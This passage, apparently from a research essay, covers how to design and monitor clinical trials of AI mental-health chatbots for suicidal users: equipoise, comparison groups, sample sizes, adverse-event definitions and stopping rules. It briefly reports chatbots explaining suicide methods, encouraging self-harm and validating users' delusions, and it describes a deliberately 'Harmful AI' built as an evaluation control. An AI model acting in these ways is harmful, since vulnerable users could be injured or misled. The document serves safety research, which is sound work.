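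Correcting the assistant has a similar effect. If a researcher tells a participant to ignore bad medical advice, the final results reflect both the chatbot's advice and the researcher's correction. Supervision can also make the chatbot more appealing, since one Sona interviewee respected the app more after learning that someone was monitoring it.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a trial in which therapists could monitor every exchange with a chatbot for cognitive behavioural therapy. No alerts or serious adverse events occurred, and the paper concludes that chatbots can be introduced without immediate harm if there are proper safeguards. That conclusion depends on the safeguards, so a company could not use the result to support a version without therapists, especially since the trial was a small pilot.

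Monitoring can also bias comparisons between groups. If only one group uses an assistant, staff can detect danger in the chats of that group alone. They may then rescue more people in that group, which would make the assistant appear protective. Giving both groups the same questionnaires and the same rules for calls reduces this difference but does not remove it, because staff must still respond to a suicide plan disclosed in a chat, and the other group has no chats in which to disclose one.

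### Partial remedies

The most useful remedy is to record what the assistant did before anyone stepped in. Independent clinicians can judge its reply to each disclosure without knowing whether staff called or how the participant fared. A reply that encouraged suicide counts as a failure even if staff called two minutes later. For the same reason, the trial report should include every rescue and correction among its results. The 15 safety interventions and 13 corrections in the Therabot trial are more informative about unsupervised use than the participants' average improvement.

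After staff have taken over a conversation, researchers can also continue it without the participant by giving a copy of the assistant the same messages and letting a simulated user carry on. This may reveal that the assistant's next reply would have been dangerous, but it cannot show what the real person would have done, since the simulated user may respond quite differently.

Researchers can also calculate the best and worst cases. Imagine a trial with 200 participants in which three suffer serious harm and staff rescue 12 others. Without supervision, the rate of serious harm would have been 1.5% if none of the 12 had come to harm and 7.5% if all of them had. This range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting only the three. Even 7.5% could be too low if other participants hid their thoughts or the team missed their disclosures.

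Keeping the response brief also helps. Brenner and colleagues mostly reminded participants of resources they already had, so that the calls did not become a second treatment. Staff should do more when the danger requires it, and record how long each contact lasted and what they offered. At the end of the trial, researchers can ask participants in an anonymous survey whether they hid suicidal thoughts. Knorr and Ammerman recommend such a follow-up, though people who lied to avoid a call may not admit it later.

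A trial could also measure the effect of calls directly by randomly assigning people at low risk to receive either a call or an automatic message, since most of Nock's panel considered a message sufficient for them. Researchers could then compare how often each group later disclosed suicidal thoughts, answered the phone or got help. They should not randomly withhold calls from people with a plan and intent to act, so the effect of rescue would remain least certain for those in the greatest danger.

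## Comparison groups, rare harms and stopping rules

Hull and colleagues found that depression had worsened in only 5 of the 217 people they could still assess after six weeks with the chatbot Ash. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have got worse without Ash. Random assignment solves this problem, but it raises an ethical concern because the researchers choose what each person gets, and one option may turn out to be worse.

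### Equipoise

Researchers may assign people at random when there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better. London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, explain how the idea developed. The earliest version required the individual researcher to have no preference. Hardly any expert has none, and the first few results would usually create one long before the trial ended. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which considers the whole community of informed experts instead. Under his standard, a trial is fair if these experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if each of them is quite sure.

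London and colleagues separate two conditions within it. The first, concern for welfare, forbids researchers from knowingly giving anyone an option known or credibly believed to be worse than another available one. In practice, at least a reasonable minority of informed experts must favour each option. The second, social value, requires that the result be likely to improve care. If experts have good evidence that two options are equally good, comparing them again wastes money. If they know too little to have a view, cheaper and safer research should come first, which for AI assistants means simulation.

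The question of how an assistant should respond to a suicidal person who refuses outside help probably meets both conditions. Current assistants respond in different ways, psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply is, and nobody has shown which approach gets people to seek help. An assistant that explains suicide methods fails the first condition because no informed expert would recommend doing so.

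Simulations can include a deliberately harmful system for comparison. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* included a "Harmful AI", a Gemini model instructed to do harm, to check that the evaluation could distinguish a dangerous therapist from a competent one. Researchers could not ethically give such a system to people, even to volunteers who gave informed consent. People can consent to an uncertain risk, but their consent doesn't justify harm that researchers expect, especially to someone who may currently think they deserve it.

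### Waiting lists and usual care

The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list. People who used Therabot improved more, but they might have improved as much with another chatbot or the same amount of human attention, and Heinz and colleagues want future trials to include an active comparison. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, which tested the waiting-list design itself, urges caution about making people wait when they are ready to change. Waiting lists are even harder to justify for people at significant risk of suicide. Nugent and colleagues report that experts generally consider placebo-controlled trials unethical for this group, and a waiting list offers even less than a placebo. A waiting list is also a poor comparison for a general assistant, because people on the list can open ChatGPT whenever they like.

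Usual care means whatever treatment and support participants would have had anyway. It is fair to people who have a clinician, but someone without one may get no more than they would on a waiting list. Some trials therefore improve it. In *Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS) compared to enhanced treatment*, a trial with suicidal inpatients in Germany, both groups get twice as many therapy sessions as the hospital guarantees other patients on the ward. Webb and van Gelder (2025), in *A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self*, give every participant a coping plan, or a safety plan if the person is suicidal, and add virtual-reality sessions for only some of them. An AI trial should do the same. However, a safety plan may prevent some harm in both groups, which makes any difference between them harder to detect.

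People who receive only usual care are not necessarily worse off. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) describes a trial with 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. One group received usual care alone. A second was also offered care management, with regular outreach and follow-up. A third was also offered online training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, with messages from a coach.

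Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 people offered skills training harmed themselves, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care. The rate of self-harm was 29% higher in the group offered training (hazard ratio 1.29, 97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Care management did not significantly change the rate. The skills came from a respected therapy, and a reviewer might have found nothing wrong with the messages.

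We don't know why the training did harm. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, risk was highest among people who started a programme and stopped within three months. Trying something that didn't help may have left them more hopeless, or people who were already getting worse may have been more likely to stop. People who try an AI assistant for a fortnight and abandon it could also be at higher risk, which is another reason to keep following people after they stop using it.

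### The Woebot trial

A rules-based chatbot, which follows scripts people wrote in advance, is a better comparison for finding out what generated text adds. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In October 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 160 US adults to use a generative version (81 people) or a rules-based version with the same features (79 people) for two weeks.

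Participants did not know which version they had. Some 66% of those with the generative version correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of those with the rules-based version. We would expect these figures if two-thirds of each group had guessed "generative". Keeping participants unaware helps a safety trial, because people who know they are testing the riskier product may be quicker to blame it for a bad week.

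Satisfaction was similar in both groups. No serious adverse events occurred, and the team attributed no adverse events to Woebot. After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. They noted four undesirable replies. In one, Woebot told someone with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The other three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish.

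These are good results for a carefully restricted product, but we can learn little from them about suicidal users. The trial excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year. A filter also checked every message and answered worrying ones with helplines instead of passing them to the language model. It flagged messages from 17 people in the generative group, so the trial didn't test the model on the messages that mattered most. Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed most of the authors. The trial lasted two weeks, with no later follow-up.

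Assigning suicidal people to a rules-based chatbot could be fair, since clinicians can approve every reply beforehand and some would prefer it to a generative one, though others might worry that a script would seem cold to someone in crisis. But a company that makes a general assistant is unlikely to replace it with a script, so the result would not help the company much.

### The existing assistant, with or without new safeguards

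Participants could instead keep using the assistant they already have. This adds the least risk, and it is the right comparison for a new product meant to replace that assistant. In the nearest example, Ye and colleagues assigned students to a purpose-built mindfulness chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. Participants kept up their practice in 71.4% of weeks with the purpose-built chatbot, 53.3% with the web page and 42.3% with the general-purpose chatbot. When use differs this much, one group may suffer less harm simply because it used its product less. Researchers should therefore report harms both per person and per hour of use.

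If participants keep their own assistants, the comparison group will use several products and versions, and the researchers have to record which ones. The researchers also have duties towards this group, even though they did not choose the products. If simulations show that one of the assistants readily gives out suicide methods, and a safer one is free, the researchers should warn participants who use the less safe assistant and help them switch.

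Another option is to give everyone the same assistant, with all its existing protections, and add a safeguard for a random half. For example, after someone discloses suicidal thoughts, the safeguard might offer a text conversation with a trained person. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether this would help, because some users may welcome the offer and others may stop confiding in the assistant. Campellone and colleagues suggest the reverse, a "dismantling" study that would remove layers of protection to measure what each contributes. That is a good idea with simulated users, but taking a working crisis filter away from suicidal people would violate the concern for welfare.

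The last of these five comparisons seems the best for a first trial with people at risk. It gives everybody at least what they could get outside the trial, and a company can act on the result immediately. But it can't show whether suicidal people would be better off with no assistant. To study that, researchers could offer a random half of participants help with using their assistant less, since informed people disagree about whether using it less would be good for them.

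### What an absence of harm can rule out

Suppose that each of n people independently has the same probability p of suffering some harm. The probability that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that would make such a lucky result happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no harm occurs among n people, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no harm among 106 people, about the number who received Therabot straight away, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%. For the 81 people with the generative Woebot, the limit is 3.7%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 people and no events. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean harm to 1,200 of the 1.2 million suicidal users in OpenAI's weekly estimate.

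The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Clinicians found no missed crises in the 1,200 Ash sessions they checked, but the true rate could be 0.25%. At that rate, the software would have missed about 19 crises across all the sessions it had not flagged, compared with the 76 it caught.

Comparing two groups takes many more people, because some harm will occur in both. The approximate number needed in each group is:

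n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting one that does. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. With only 200 people per group, the skills training trial would have recorded about seven cases of self-harm with the training and five without, a difference too small for anyone to notice a problem.

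Researchers need fewer participants if they enroll people at higher risk. In the trial of the OTX-202 app with psychiatric inpatients, about 8% of the comparison group attempted suicide. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 255 people per group, roughly a ninth of the number needed at 1%. This is a scientific reason to include such people, but the team would be planning a trial in which dozens of participants will probably attempt suicide. That is acceptable only if the team has good reason to think that neither option being compared will lead to more attempts, and if it provides the clinical contact needed to respond.

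### Outcomes that occur more often

Suicide attempts are rare, so most trials will have to rely on more common outcomes. Suicidal ideation is the obvious choice, and a marked increase in it is worth preventing in itself. But everyone in the skills training trial had reported frequent suicidal thoughts, and only about 3% harmed themselves over 18 months. Researchers may therefore learn little about attempts from a small change in average ideation.

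Help-seeking is closer to what an assistant is supposed to encourage. But more calls to a crisis line could mean that the assistant gave good advice or that it made people feel worse. Even when people take up help, it may not prevent self-harm. Of the people offered care management, 31% took it up, and everyone offered it, taken as a group, self-harmed about as often as people in usual care. Researchers should report distress alongside help-seeking, so that readers can see whether both rose.

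Unsafe replies occur often enough to count, and the assistant clearly produced them. But a low count is weak evidence of safety, because a conversation can do harm even if a clinician would not mark any single reply as unsafe. A trial could test whether unsafe replies lead to harm by checking whether participants' suicidal thoughts worsen in the hours after replies that independent clinicians rated unsafe. People may get worse replies when they already feel worse, so the analysis would have to account for how they felt beforehand.

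Experts' impressions are the weakest substitute. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, asked 20 psychology professionals to try a chatbot called Mind Guardian while playing someone in distress. They rated it about 6 out of 7, including on the statement that they could calm their emotions after chatting with it. The paper concludes that the chatbot can provide effective support to a large group of people with suicidal ideation, although the evaluation did not recruit anyone for being suicidal.

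### Defining an adverse event

When a trial reports no adverse events, readers need to know what would have counted as one. Yet none of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed in 2026 defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot. Only the Woebot and Therabot trials reported a formal process for monitoring such events. Olisaeloka and colleagues also note that the FDA's advisers have recommended definitions specific to AI.

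Other internet trials offer useful starting definitions of adverse events. *Early Support after Exposure to Trauma (EASE)*, a protocol for an online programme to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, counts any unfavourable experience as an adverse event. Its serious events include death, attempted suicide, serious self-harm, and acute mania or psychosis. *Blueprint 2*, a trial of a coping app for people who have survived heart or lung failure, counts a distress score that newly crosses a threshold and any suicidal ideation reported to staff. In a trial that recruits suicidal people, almost everyone would meet the suicidal ideation criterion on the first day, so researchers should look for a change from each person's usual level.

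These definitions cover what happens to the participant but not what the assistant does. They may also miss social harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Many reports also described consequences for relationships and work.

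The following definition is a proposal for trials with people at risk.

| Event | What counts | How the team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | The assistant describes a suicide method, encourages self-harm, confirms a delusion or discourages someone from getting help, even if the person comes to no harm | Independent clinicians read flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest |
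| Missed danger | Someone discloses intent or a plan, and the assistant ignores it or the software sends no alert | The same clinicians compare conversations with alerts and survey answers |
| Dependence | Someone tries to use the assistant less and cannot, or loses sleep, work or contact with other people because of it | Staff ask about it in regular interviews |
| Worsening | Suicidal thoughts, delusions or disordered eating rise well above the person's usual level, or the person harms themselves, during the trial or within three months of its end | Everyone answers the same surveys, and staff call after access to the assistant ends |

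An event should count as serious if it involves death, a suicide attempt, self-harm that needs treatment, acute psychosis or mania, or hospital admission. A reply that encourages suicide should also count as serious when the reader is suicidal, even if no harm follows, just as a hospital would investigate a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time.

The trial report should list the assistant's mistakes separately from people's injuries. The mistakes show what the developer has to fix, and the injuries can be compared between groups, including a group without an assistant. The team should record injuries whether or not it thinks the assistant was responsible, because otherwise the results will depend on investigators' guesses about which injuries are unrelated.

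The three months after the trial matter because some people will lose a companion when it ends. The three-month limit is a judgement, since no trial has measured how long a reaction to that loss lasts. Researchers could also let people reduce their use gradually, or help them plan what to do at the times of day they used the assistant most.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies in advance which events will pause or end a trial. Without one, investigators who have spent years preparing the study must decide when to stop, and they may see each death as a tragic exception. Webb and van Gelder, for example, plan to enrol 60 people aged 18 to 24 in their virtual-reality trial. After two serious adverse events in a row, they will pause the trial and decide whether to continue.

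Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, have a more detailed rule for a trial of an AI coach with 86 elite athletes in South Korea. They will suspend enrolment and all coaching immediately if any of these occurs:

- two alerts at the highest level of danger
- a suicide attempt or a death by suicide
- a psychiatric admission, or another serious event, that the study psychiatrist considers possibly related to the trial
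- one confirmed case in which the software missed a disclosure at the highest level

The investigator must notify the ethics board within 24 hours and send it a report within five working days. Only the board can let enrolment resume. Participants continue with their scheduled assessments in the meantime, so the team stays in contact with them when they may need attention. A clinician reads a random 10% of sessions, plus every session in the week before a serious alert, to find missed disclosures.

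This rule suits athletes, few of whom are likely to be suicidal. Among people who recently attempted suicide, two alerts might arrive on the first day, and a trial that stopped at the first attempt would rarely finish. A stopping rule for this group has to allow for attempts that would have happened anyway. Suppose 8% of participants would attempt suicide without the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, we would expect four attempts among 50 people using it. A team might decide to stop at eight, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But if the assistant doubled the risk, the team would still have a 44% chance of seeing fewer than eight attempts and continuing the trial.

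Counting attempts is therefore too slow to be the only protection. The team can pause the trial much sooner in response to harmful replies, because an assistant should never encourage suicide. For people at high risk, a reasonable rule would be to pause after one reply that encourages suicide or explains a method, one disclosure of suicidal intent that the assistant misses, or any serious event that a reviewer outside the team thinks the assistant may have contributed to. The team should also review every attempt within days, and end the trial if attempts in one group pass a limit set beforehand.

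A team can pause a study without cutting everyone off at once. Suddenly losing the assistant could hurt someone who relies on it, so staff should call participants, explain what has happened and offer human support as they switch it off. If the fault is in a new safeguard, the team may be able to return people to the previous version.

### The safety monitoring board

A safety monitoring board is an independent group that reviews harms during a trial and can recommend stopping it. Back and colleagues did not appoint one because their trial is small, short and run at one centre, with no early analysis of whether the coach works. They rely on the ethics board and the study psychiatrist instead. This is reasonable for a trial with athletes, but a trial with suicidal people needs reviewers who are not running it. In the EASE trial, an advisory board considers the early results after the first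 18 participants, but the project owner has the final authority, which an AI company should not have over a trial of its own product.

*Project Safe Guard–Trauma (PSG-T)*, a trial of counselling on safe firearm storage, has a four-person board with expertise including suicide prevention, trial methods and statistics. The board meets after the first 20 to 30 participants have enrolled and then every six months. A one-month AI trial would end before the second meeting, so its board should meet weekly at first and be available at short notice. Its members should include someone who has been suicidal, and someone who understands how the assistant works and can tell whether a bad reply was a one-off or will happen again.

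The board can look at results that the investigators should not see, because staff who call participants might treat a group differently if they knew it was doing worse. The board compares the groups in private and asks whether informed experts who saw the same figures would still disagree about which option is better, a state called clinical equipoise. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* argues that equipoise can guide decisions about accumulating data even when researchers assign whole groups, such as clinics, rather than individuals.

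Stopping too early can also put people at risk. Three attempts in one group and none in the other could be chance. If the board ends the trial at that point, nobody will learn whether the assistant is dangerous, and people outside the trial will continue to use it. The board could instead pause enrolment, read the conversations before each attempt and decide whether the assistant may have contributed. It should send its recommendation to both the company and the ethics board, so that the company cannot ignore it without the ethics board knowing.

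### Pooled trials and monitoring after release

No single team is likely to recruit 2,300 suicidal people per group. But combining the results of 23 trials with 100 people per group could detect a rise in harm from 1% to 2%. The researchers must use the same definition of an adverse event and publish the results of every trial, including those with no adverse events. Analysts should compare the groups within each trial before combining the differences. Simply adding up all the harms could make an assistant look dangerous because its trial had sicker participants.

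Pooling trials works less well for AI than for an antidepressant, whose molecule stays the same from trial to trial. Two trials of ChatGPT a year apart test different systems, so a combined result could average a dangerous old version with a safer new one. Pooling trials of one safeguard, such as an offer to text with a person, across several assistants would be more useful. If the safeguard helps in most of them, it will probably help in the next version too.

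Only monitoring after release can include enough people to study harms as rare as 1 in 1,000. Voluntary reports are the easiest data to collect, and they can reveal kinds of harm that nobody expected. However, they cannot show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences but didn't report them, or how many used the same chatbots without trouble.

The skills training trial is a better model. Its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, describes how researchers identified patients from their health records, assigned them at random and looked for suicide attempts in medical, insurance and death records, so they could count harm even among people who ignored every message. Records miss self-harm that never leads to treatment, but they miss it in all groups. The researchers never contacted the usual-care group,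 which would be hard to defend for users who had told an AI assistant that they wanted to die.

An AI company could adapt this method when it introduces a new safeguard. It would ask adult users for permission to link their accounts to health and death records, give the safeguard to a random half of the volunteers first, and let outside researchers compare the two groups under a safety monitoring board. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 47,000 people, or roughly 4% of the suicidal users OpenAI estimates it has each week. Volunteers would differ from other users, and many suicidal people would refuse to share their medical records with an AI company. A health service could hold the linked data instead, so the company would never learn which of its users had been in hospital.
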